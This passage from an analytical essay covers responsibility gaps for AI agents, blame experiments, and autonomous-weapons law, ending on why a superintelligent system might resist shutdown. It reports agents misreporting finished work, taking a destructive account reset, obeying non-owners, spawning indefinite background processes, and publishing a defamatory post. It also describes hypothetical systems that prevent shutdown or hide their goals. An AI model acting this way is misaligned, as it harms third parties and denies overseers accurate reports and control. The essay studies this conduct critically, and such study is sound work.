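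Each company's score can be very small, though. If a plant had twenty safeguards, any two failures were enough to cause a leak, and all twenty failed, each would score only 1/19. The score measures how much the leak depended on a failure, and is a poor guide to how badly anyone behaved. A maker who skipped an inspection has not behaved any better just because nineteen others did the same.

Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the score a person should expect given what she knows. Suppose an engineer switches off one safeguard, believing that there is a 90% chance that both others work, an 8% chance that one has failed, and a 2% chance that both have. Her action would score 0, 1 or 1/2 in these cases, so her degree of blame is

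(0.90 × 0) + (0.08 × 1) + (0.02 × ½) = 0.09

If she had known that one of the others was broken and the third was working, it would be 1. This captures part of the knowledge condition, but if we use her actual beliefs, an engineer who never bothers to ask about the other safeguards receives too little blame. We would have to use the probabilities she *should* have had, which the formula can't provide.

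*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this approach with a similar one in law, the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which can handle cases with several sufficient causes. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. When all three safeguards fail and any two failures are enough for a leak, each failure is necessary to a sufficient pair, so all three count as causes.

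### Decisions that no member could have prevented

Philosophers also speak of a responsibility gap, or *responsibility void*, when a group makes a bad decision for which no individual member is responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a strict definition, under which a person is responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it no matter what anyone else did.

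In one of their examples, a prisoner will be executed unless both a clemency board and the governor support his petition. Both refuse, and he later turns out to be innocent. Neither could have saved him alone, so by this definition neither is responsible. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a score of 1/2, because either refusal would have been decisive if the other party had supported the petition. Most people would agree with Chockler and Halpern. The definition leaves a void because it requires that a member be able to *guarantee* a good outcome, which few members of any group can do.

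The strict definition can also hold the wrong person responsible. Jiang and Naumov describe a driver who brakes at a yellow light and is hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop. The driver in front could have guaranteed safety by continuing and the lorry driver couldn't, so under the definition only the driver in front is responsible. This may fairly describe who had control, but it doesn't show that the driver in front is to blame.

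Still, the definition is useful for designing procedures, because changing the order of decisions sometimes removes a void. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men. A man and a woman must appear in the same colour, and each dancer owns a red, a white and a blue costume. If they all choose at once and pick three different colours, nobody could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses last, after seeing the men's colours, she can always match one of them, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't. If she chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion, and warn that each man may blame the other.

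*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no responsibility void if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". This means that however the decision unfolds, at some point one member can settle it either way, though the others may influence who that member is. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, when members decide in turn, only an elected dictatorship can ensure that responsibility never falls on more than one member.

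A company could apply these results by having one person approve everything its agents do. But the theorems are about power and don't account for attention. If she has to approve a thousand actions a day, she has the power to decide each one, but she will probably agree to most of them without looking. She would then be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little practical chance of preventing.

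In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) propose that when no one is responsible for an outcome, we ask who is responsible for that gap. If an academic conference fails to review a paper because nobody assigned a reviewer, no reviewer is responsible, but the committee's chair is responsible for the gap. There may also be a gap at this level, for example if the chair falls ill and nobody replaces her, so they repeat the question. They prove that if the members of a group act once each in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones did, someone is always responsible at some level. With three members, it takes at most three levels.

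This supports looking for the integrator, whose role resembles the chair's. But software agents rarely take turns so neatly, and being responsible at the third level may mean very little. Jiang and Naumov also show that, even for these simple procedures, no efficient method of checking for voids works in every case.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

*The Accountability Horizon* makes a much stronger claim, which is that above a certain level of autonomy no way of assigning responsibility can be legitimate. It sets four requirements:

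- **Attributability.** Only those who causally contributed to an outcome get a share of the responsibility.
- **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share may exceed the probability of the outcome, given their action and what they knew.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one share must be large enough to matter.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to exactly 1.

The theorem applies to groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, such as a doctor who acts on a program's advice and feeds the results back into it. It measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside human approval by how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. If the least autonomous agent in the loop scores A, the paper proves that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − A. With n members, human and machine, the shares can therefore add up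 to at most n × (1 − A). That is less than 1 whenever

A > 1 − 1/n

For three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, each member's share is at most 0.3, so the shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In the paper's invented examples, A is 0.175 for a hospital and 0.621 for a trading firm, both below the threshold. This does not apply to groups without such loops.

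The mathematics also relies on the idealised assumptions that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of following human wishes and following its own policy, that the loop settles into a stable state, and that agents have some foresight of an outcome exactly when they help to cause it. Agents that keep provoking each other, for example, may never settle. The four requirements matter more than these assumptions, and some of them are hard to accept.

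A drunk driver might have a 1% chance of hitting someone on her way home. If she does, the foreseeability requirement limits her share of the responsibility to 1%, though she is plainly to blame. The shares must add up to 100%, so the requirements conflict even in a case with one person and no AI. *The Accountability Horizon* avoids this conflict below its threshold by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 100%, but for a rare accident they usually won't.

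Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided among the parties. We have seen that degrees of responsibility don't work this way, and neither does the law when it makes each of several wrongdoers liable for the victim's whole loss. *The Accountability Horizon* cites this legal rule in support of completeness, but the rule shows that the wrongdoers' responsibilities can add up to more than 1.

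The theorem also assumes that only members of the loop can cause the outcome. This leaves out the company that connected the agents, which is often the first place to look for responsibility. If the letting company's agents mislead each other until a pipe bursts, the decision to connect them was one of the causes.

The paper is too optimistic in letting machines hold shares of responsibility. In a loop of one person and two agents with A at 0.6, the shares can total up to 1.2, so the paper counts the group as governable. But the person's share can't exceed 0.4, so the machines must hold at least 0.6. If machines can't be responsible, most of the responsibility is still missing.

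The theorem held in all 3,000 randomly generated groups the paper tested. This confirms that the calculations match the theory, but doesn't show that real companies resemble the model. The paper's more practical advice is to avoid small loops in which agents adapt to the people who are supposed to check them.

### Two weeks with six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents deal with several people at once. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, a free agent framework, and gave each an email account, long-term memory and control of its own virtual computer. Four ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also talk to it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

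In one case, a researcher named Natalie told an agent named Ash a made-up password and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the whole account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved this twice. Ash then wiped its own email setup, which its owner, Chris, had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email on the provider's website.

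Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with Natalie, Chris, the framework's developers, the model's maker or the agent itself, and leave the question open. They say agents can produce outcomes "for which no single human actor can reasonably claim responsibility". This case doesn't seem so difficult. If it hadn't been an experiment, Natalie would be to blame for approving a drastic step that affected someone else's property. Chris would bear some blame for letting strangers give orders to an agent with so much power.

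Other findings are more troubling because they would make an accident harder to investigate. Agents often reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, so their reports could mislead an investigator. They carried out most harmless-looking requests from people who weren't their owners, so knowing who owns an agent doesn't tell us who gave the order. One agent turned brief requests into background programs that ran indefinitely. It also mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself. In another case, an agent sent a second agent instructions that an outsider could edit, without anyone asking it to.

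Agents can also correct each other. After Natalie asked two of them to move a file, the agent that refused warned the one that agreed, and the two settled on a more cautious policy.

The study was designed to find failures and doesn't estimate how common they are. The software was at an early stage, and the researchers deliberately gave the agents few restrictions. A company that deployed agents in the same way would have little excuse for any failures that followed.

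### An agent without a known operator

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent, called MJ Rathbun, was still active and that nobody had claimed responsibility for it.

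The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment", apologised to Shambaugh, and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication. A copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki adds that the operator had switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

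The operator is to blame but hard to find, like whoever dropped the chewing gum on the city street, so there is no responsibility gap. Even if the operator couldn't have predicted the post, they chose to leave the agent running for another six days, and someone who lets an agent act on its own should check what it publishes. But Shambaugh received an apology only because the operator chose to give one, and he still doesn't know whom he could sue.

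### Identities, logs and a named integrator

Giving every agent an identity would help people like Shambaugh. Shapira and colleagues discuss proposals for identifiers that can be traced to a person or company, and report that the US standards agency, NIST, made agent identity a priority of an initiative it announced in February 2026. An identifier could work like a number plate, which lets a court find a car's owner without revealing the owner to passers-by. Websites could refuse agents without one, though some agents would then pretend to be human. An identifier also leads only to the agent's owner, so in Ash's case it would have led to Chris, although the request came from Natalie.

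Finding who gave an order requires a record of delegation. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose that every agent and human supervisor sign each message they send and cite the messages they are acting on. A shared record stores the messages so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. After an accident, the system reruns events without a particular message to see whether the harm still happens, and uses Chockler and Halpern's formula to score each participant's responsibility. It can also count omissions, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt.

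Ordinary logs are much less helpful. Du and Chen cite an earlier benchmark on which the best AI judges identified the agent at fault 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. In their own tests on teams of language models solving maths problems, Audita cut the judges' errors to about a third. In simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, the judges always named a culprit while Audita named none, which matters for operators who might otherwise become scapegoats.

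Audita requires a complete record of communication between the participants, digital signatures that nobody has stolen, and software that it can rerun exactly. Rerunning a model that a company accesses over the internet may give different results and therefore provide only statistical evidence. If two agents influence each other through a shared file instead of messages, the record may miss the influence altogether.

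Audita also finds someone culpable only if they broke a duty registered beforehand. In the heating example, a complete record would show that the framework dropped the date. But if nobody had a registered duty to check how the products worked together, Audita would list several causes of the flood but no culprit.

A contract can name an integrator, who must test the assembled agent and retest it whenever a supplier changes a part. Gabison and Xian think contracts are a good way to divide liability because AI providers can't anticipate everything their customers will do, but they say legislators and courts must first clarify each side's rights. Otherwise a large supplier might use its standard terms to make its smallest customer the integrator. Cooper and colleagues point out that software companies have long used such terms to avoid liability.

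The integrator must also be able to do the job. If the framework's makers won't explain which information it drops, the letting company can stop the system but can't tell when it should. Suppliers should have to provide that information and give notice of changes, and should remain liable for faults they conceal.

The bookseller downstairs hasn't signed any of these contracts, so they shouldn't limit whom she can sue, but she can use them to work out where to start.

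## Whether someone must be blamed or only made to pay

If the bookseller receives £40,000 for her ruined stock, she may not care much whether anyone was at fault. But suppose a driverless lorry kills a child, the haulage firm's insurer pays the parents promptly and in full, and a careful inquiry finds nobody to blame. Many parents would feel that something was still missing. If they are right, strict liability and insurance can't close every responsibility gap, however well lawyers design them.

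### The retribution gap

*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) describes a gap that arises when people want to punish someone for a harm but no one deserves punishment. Danaher thinks gaps in compensation are fairly easy to close. Punishment is harder to arrange because it is unjust unless the person punished deserves it.

Danaher also holds that a person deserves punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. An engineer who skipped one routine test may have been merely negligent, in which case the parents could blame her and sue her employer, but she wouldn't deserve prison. A retribution gap can therefore exist even where there is no responsibility gap, because someone can be to blame but not enough to deserve the punishment people want.

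There is good evidence that people want wrongdoers punished. In experiments, they will punish someone who breaks a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. The psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley found that people match punishments to how serious the wrong was and how much the wrongdoer was to blame, and that some who say they favour deterrence still punish this way. Fining an organisation often doesn't satisfy people. After the 2008 financial crisis, many wanted individual bankers punished as well as their banks.

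A strict believer in retribution could reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this but worries about what people will do when their wish to punish goes unsatisfied. They may blame a scapegoat, such as an operator in a moral crumple zone. They may also lose trust in courts that never seem to find a culprit, and some may take the law into their own hands. Or they may start to doubt retribution itself, which opponents of retributive punishment would welcome.

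### Learning to accept accidents

In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) replies that wanting to punish someone is no evidence that punishment would be right. He relies on the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's argument that anger at wrongdoers probably evolved because punishing them had useful effects, such as deterring others. If so, we would feel that wrongdoers deserved to suffer whether or not this was true, so the feeling is no evidence that punishment has any value apart from its effects.

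This argument may apply too widely. Parents' love for their children also evolved because of its effects, yet few people conclude that parents have no reason to love their children. But Kraaijeveld needs only the weaker claim that it is wrong to punish people who have done nothing to deserve it, and believers in retribution agree with that.

Kraaijeveld's example is a series of attacks on self-driving vans near Phoenix after an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. People threw rocks at the vans, slashed their tyres, and drove in front of them and braked hard. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be certain the attackers wanted retribution. If they did, they targeted the wrong company, since the vans belonged to Waymo, and they endangered backup drivers who had nothing to do with the crash.

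He thinks people can learn to control the urge with a technique that psychologists use against unconscious racial bias. They rehearse a plan such as "if a robot has harmed someone and I can't find anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is not the right response", until the thought comes automatically. This could help a newspaper reader who is angry about a crash. It is a lot to ask of the child's parents, who would also need to know already that nobody was to blame.

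Familiarity may make people more accepting of killer robots. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, expect people's horror of them to fade, much as reluctance to use supermarket self-checkouts did. Deaths are more serious than problems at a checkout, but we do accept some deaths without looking for someone to blame, for example when lightning strikes a walker.

Kneer and Christen warn in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* that people who get used to robot accidents for which nobody is punished may stop wanting to punish anyone, even when somebody was at fault. A company that skipped its safety tests would benefit if the public regarded every crash as bad luck.

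### Punishing the machine

Perhaps people could punish the robot instead. Danaher considers whether this might give them the kind of relief Basil Fawlty gets in the television comedy *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. People do seem willing to hold robots to account. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game where players had to find seven objects. The experimenters made sure that everyone found more than seven, but Robovie always told them they had found five. 65% of players held the robot at least somewhat accountable, while none held a vending machine accountable.

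The Gradient argues that punishing some future robots would be reasonable as well as satisfying. A robot that works among people has to learn from their criticism. Its designers could therefore give it "machine guilt", a state that marks an action as wrong and changes the robot's future choices. Such a robot would deserve blame within the area it was trained for, even if it felt nothing.

Sparrow held that nothing counts as punishment unless it causes suffering. The Gradient replies that we make human offenders suffer as a means to other ends, such as teaching them, deterring others and condemning what they did. If a robot can learn the lesson without pain, that is better. According to The Gradient, the remaining reason to want pain is that we enjoy seeing wrongdoers hurt, and that isn't worth defending.

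The argument has several difficulties. The Gradient concedes that harmless treatment may not strictly be punishment, and that designers could build a robot that corrected itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. But this "punishment" is hard to distinguish from a software update. If a drone kills a woman's son, she is unlikely to feel that justice has been done when the army tells her the drone has revised its settings. Destroying the drone might seem more like justice, but a thousand copies of it could still be in use.

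Danaher also points out that manufacturers could exploit our willingness to blame machines. If people blame a robot more when it looks human, a company has a reason to give it a face, so that the robot attracts anger that should go to the company.

### Whom people blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame between a driver and an automated car, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, each of which could be a human or a machine. In some stories the main driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100, and in every version of the experiment they blamed the human more than the machine.

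| Version | Participants | Extra points of blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 786 | 16.9 |
| Repeat with different comparison cars | 382 | 17.5 |
| Car must hit either one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Story presented as a news article | 375 | 10.7 |
| News article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

(The first three figures combine ratings of blame with ratings of how far each driver caused the death.)

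People seem to blame a machine less when it shares control with a human. When both drivers were machines, participants gave each an average of 68 points. A machine received 57 when the second driver was human and 53 when the main driver was human, although it behaved the same way in each case. If only one driver had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, and whether it was human made no reliable difference.

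This resembles the reaction to the Tempe crash, after which prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient towards manufacturers, and that lawmakers may need to set safety standards themselves. But the national sample gives much weaker support for this than the first test does. A difference of 2.6 points out of 100 could easily disappear in a real trial, where jurors hear days of evidence.

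Kneer and Christen tested a version of Sparrow's example on 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Roughly half the participants read about an experienced human pilot called Woods, and the rest read about an AI pilot called EMEX2. Both groups then rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

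Participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large.) But on average they still rated the AI's responsibility above the middle of the scale, though in Japan the difference from the middle was too small to be reliable.

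Participants also held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations. Kneer and Christen found no reliable difference between the human and AI versions in the responsibility assigned to the general and the pilot together. Participants seem to have wanted to assign a similar amount of responsibility in either case, and to have moved some of it from the pilot to the general when the pilot was a machine.

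These results support Danaher's claim that people look for someone to hold responsible. They don't show that the search leaves people frustrated, because the participants found two candidates. The study had only about 50 people per version in each country, so it could have missed a modest difference in the total. It also used a single story, in which a general had sent the aircraft. A story about a holiday-letting company's heating agent might have given different results.

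More recent experiments complicate the idea that people blame machines less than humans. In the three studies in *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was human. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whichever was the machine. But in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a careless developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user and hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Participants judged the developer about the same whether it had ignored its safety evaluations for profit or never carried any out.

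Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask the question. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) observes that people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents, even though other studies find that people blame artificial agents less. It suggests that people who have seen a harm look for an agent to blame, and may blame the only one the researcher mentions. A study that asks only about the car could therefore find more blame for it than a study that also asks about the driver.

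Blame can also affect compensation, because many courts reduce a victim's damages by her own share of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, compares how people divide fault when the AI can receive a share and when it can't. Suppose jurors assess a loss of £100,000 and assign 50% of the fault to a company, 30% to its AI and 20% to the victim. Because the AI can't pay, the victim's compensation depends on how the court treats the AI's share. If no one pays that share, she receives £50,000. If the court divides it between the company and the victim in proportion to their fault, the company pays 50/70 of the loss, or about £71,400. If the court treats the AI's fault as the company's, she receives £80,000, which is £30,000 more than in the first case on the same findings of fault.

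### Blame given and blame deserved

Experiments like these can help predict what juries will do, which companies will escape criticism and who is likely to become a scapegoat. They can also test psychological claims such as Danaher's. They can't show who deserves blame, because people may blame the wrong person.

*完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, a study of accidents with fully driverless vehicles, found that people in China and South Korea hold the occupants more responsible than they would hold passengers in an ordinary taxi. This was because participants expected the occupants to foresee what might happen if they used a driverless car, not because they thought the occupants had more control over the driving. But someone asleep in the back of a robotaxi can't foresee a particular crash any better than someone asleep in the back of a taxi with a driver. We have to judge whether the participants' reason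 is a good one, because surveying more people won't settle it.

The same problem arises with robots. Danaher cites one study in which people held less human-looking robots less responsible, and another in which people blamed a robot less if it explained its actions. If surveys determined who deserved blame, a manufacturer could change who deserved it by changing how the robot looked.

Philosophers can still learn from the results. If nearly everyone blames a general who sent an AI pilot, anyone who thinks the general is innocent should explain what those people have misunderstood. There may be a good explanation, such as that participants assumed the general knew about a risk nobody had told him about.

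### What a war crime requires

People harmed by a robot usually have less chance of compensation in war than in peacetime. US law, for example, doesn't let people sue the government over the combat activities of its forces in wartime. A state that breaks the laws of war may owe compensation, but usually to another state. Armies sometimes make payments to bereaved families without admitting fault. International law instead offers the prospect that someone will stand trial, so a gap in blame matters more in war than on the roads.

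The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge for a war crime. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Killing soldiers who have surrendered is a war crime, but an officer who sends a drone to attack a factory and later learns that it bombed prisoners neither intended nor expected this.

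Suppose a commander knew that the drone picked the wrong target in 1% of attacks, and she ordered 300 attacks. The chance that all of them would hit the right target is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she could be about 95% sure of at least one mistake. A prosecutor might argue that she therefore knew what would happen. But she didn't know which attack would go wrong. An artillery officer who fires 300 shells may be just as sure that one will land off target, and the law doesn't treat every such officer as a war criminal.

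*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) explains two doctrines that the legal scholar Neha Jain has applied to autonomous weapons. Under the first, a person can commit a crime through someone else who isn't responsible for it. In Danaher's example, Grace mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. Grace, not her son, is guilty of the murder. An officer who deliberately uses a robot to kill prisoners is guilty of killing them in the same way. The doctrine doesn't cover anything the robot does that the officer never intended.

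The second doctrine, command responsibility, can apply when the superior didn't want the crime to happen. It has three main requirements:

- The superior had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime.
- She knew about the crime or, if she was a military commander, should have known. The standard for civilian superiors is more lenient.
- She failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crime or have the offenders punished.

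### Out of radio contact

*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* notes that autonomous weapons are especially useful where humans react too slowly or the enemy disrupts communications. The two doctrines are hardest to apply in these same conditions. Once a drone has lost contact, the officer can't recall it and may not know for hours what it has done. She can't discipline it afterwards either. A more basic problem is that command responsibility makes a superior answer for her subordinates' crimes, and a machine that can't form a criminal intention hasn't committed a crime.

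A court could ignore these difficulties and convict her anyway, but the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita is a well-known warning against this. After the Second World War, a US military tribunal tried him for atrocities his troops had committed in the Philippines. His communications had broken down, and he said he hadn't known about the crimes. The tribunal convicted him, and he was hanged in 1946. Danaher says the verdict strikes many people as unjust, and that later versions of the doctrine were less strict. He fears a similar injustice if the law makes the heads of robotics companies responsible for everything their robots do.

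Unlike Yamashita, an officer who launches a drone into an area where the enemy is jamming radio signals chooses to lose contact. If she knew from test reports that the drone couldn't recognise a white flag, she has no good excuse for what it does when soldiers surrender.

Jain distinguishes robots that act for reasons of their own, like Sparrow's bomber, from robots that are merely unpredictable, like Matthias's elevators. Danaher suggests that a commander may find a robot with its own reasons easier to anticipate, if it behaves rationally, much as she can anticipate an experienced soldier. Merely unpredictable robots are closer to what engineers can build, and their mistakes can be strange. Whether the commander can be blamed then depends largely on how specific a risk she has to foresee, as with negligence in civilian life. Every commander knows that a weapon may hit the wrong people. If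 that knowledge were enough to convict, few officers would dare to use autonomous weapons, including any that were safer for civilians than the alternatives.

### Tolerable risk

Simpson and Müller think Sparrow asked the wrong question. In their view, whether an army may use a weapon depends on whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, not on whether someone is to blame for each death.

Simpson and Müller agree with Sparrow that an agent can be too independent for anyone else to be responsible for what it does, and yet not be responsible itself. Their example is the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in England in 1993. If the boys' parents couldn't reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But they deny that child soldiers create a similar gap. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central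 Africa, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. People who give a dangerous task to someone unfit for it are responsible for the result, and Simpson and Müller apply the same rule to people who deploy robots.

That leaves well-tested robots that sometimes malfunction. Simpson and Müller compare them to a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, which they call its "tolerance level". If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, or because a driver took a 7-ton lorry over it despite a 5-ton limit, the builder or driver is to blame. But if it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because making every bridge strong enough for such floods would waste money that could save more lives elsewhere.

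For a weapon, the tolerance level would include how often it may attack the wrong people. If engineers, regulators and officers all do their jobs and it still kills a civilian, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller therefore accept that there is a gap in blame, but don't think it makes the weapon impermissible. Someone may still owe compensation, as a drug company might for the side effects of a useful medicine.

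An obvious objection is that the civilians never agreed to the risk. The army using robots protects its own soldiers, while civilians on the other side bear the risk of malfunctions. Simpson and Müller respond with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying and a government can choose between several policies.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
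|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Help everyone equally | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Help most people by endangering a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help everyone, but some more than others | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

The third policy would save more lives than the second, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die so that others can be safer, and nobody could justify that to them. The fourth policy is unequal too, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think killer robots are permissible only if they resemble the fourth policy, which means that civilians must be in less danger from an army with robots than from an army of humans, and the remaining danger must be as low as the technology allows.

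This is a good test, but it compares two ways of fighting the same war. Suppose robots halve a civilian's risk of death in each campaign, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the government fights three campaigns instead of one because it no longer fears losing its own soldiers, the civilian's total risk rises to about 3 in 2,000. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that robots might make wars more likely, and say that their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. It would also be hard to check whether an army had met the conditions, since armies rarely publish their weapons' error rates.

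The Gradient objects that the argument would excuse too much if we applied it to people. A battalion might be so well trained that it puts civilians in less danger than any before it. If one of its soldiers murdered a prisoner, that record wouldn't excuse him, because he chose to do it. The same would be true of a robot that really chose its own ends. Simpson and Müller's reply to Sparrow therefore works for malfunctioning weapons, but not for the kind of machine in Sparrow's original example. The Gradient agrees that the reply is enough for present weapons and those likely to follow soon.

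### Responsibility along the chain of command

Marcus Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, argues that people can be held responsible where Sparrow thought no one could. He thinks Sparrow considered the programmer, the officer and the machine too separately. Armies already divide responsibility between people at different levels, and they limit what each soldier may decide. A private chooses when to fire, but others have chosen the mission, the rules for opening fire and the training. If a robot operates within the same hierarchy, its makers and its military and civilian superiors can share responsibility for what it does.

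In an army, several people make the decisions that lead to a strike. If a drone bombs prisoners, investigators can ask who approved its design, who allowed it to operate without a radio link, and who sent it to a place where soldiers were likely to surrender. A general who set a reckless policy shouldn't escape blame just because a captain launched the drone.

But if everyone in a hierarchy acted reasonably, no one deserves blame, so there is none to distribute. Criminal courts also try individuals, and five people who each made a small mistake may all lack the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires. Schulzke's approach is therefore better at identifying people who must answer for an attack than at identifying someone to convict.

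### US policy and the UN talks

US policy has rested on Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a human to approve each strike.

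Some of its other rules affect who can be blamed. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for further input. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use, although some defensive systems are exempt and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. If a weapon kills the wrong people, the reviews should show who approved it and what they knew. But "appropriate" is a flexible word, so an officer accused of using too little judgment could dispute its meaning.

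Governments have discussed these weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, which state that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" and call for a responsible chain of human command and control. These principles are close to Schulzke's view and rule out punishing a robot instead of holding people responsible. However, they are not binding, and they don't specify whom to hold responsible when everyone in the chain took care.

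By the end of 2025 the talks had not produced a treaty. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement, which might or might not be binding, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by 2026. In late 2025 a large majority in the General Assembly supported moving towards negotiations, but the United States and Russia voted against. The expert group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Even if the group agreed on the elements, states would still have to negotiate the agreement itself.

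### Weapons that already choose targets

Some weapons have selected their own targets for decades. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, can fire automatically at anything whose size, distance, speed and movement fall within set ranges. This choice is very limited, and incoming missiles are easier to tell from harmless objects than soldiers are from civilians.

There is much less evidence about weapons that select human targets themselves. The UN panel's report on the Kargu-2 in Libya didn't establish that a drone had selected a particular person by itself, or that anyone had died as a result. In Ukraine, some drones can complete an attack after jamming cuts the radio link, but typically on a target an operator has already selected. An officer who launches one is much like Sparrow's artillery officer, and the drone's autonomy doesn't excuse her if she picks the wrong target.

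## Whether superintelligent systems would be different

An officer can't recall a drone once jamming has cut its radio link, but the drone itself doesn't resist her attempts. Some researchers think a *superintelligent system*, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, could prevent people from switching it off or changing it. If so, people would lose the powers that often make them responsible for present systems just when the possible harm was greatest. Others expect people to control very capable systems with better versions of today's methods.

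| | Present systems | Superintelligent systems, if they differ in kind | Superintelligent systems, if they differ in degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | People often notice a problem too late | The system anticipates attempts to stop it and prevents them | Automatic cut-offs act when people are too slow |
| Updating | The maker can usually retrain or replace the system | The system protects its goals or hides them | The maker keeps finding faults and correcting them |
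| Combining | Companies join parts and may not understand the result | One agent has every ability it needs to act alone | Many limited services add up to very high capability |

### Why a capable system might resist shutdown

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at the right moments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that this might fail with a machine much more capable than we are, because staying switched on, like acquiring resources, helps with almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

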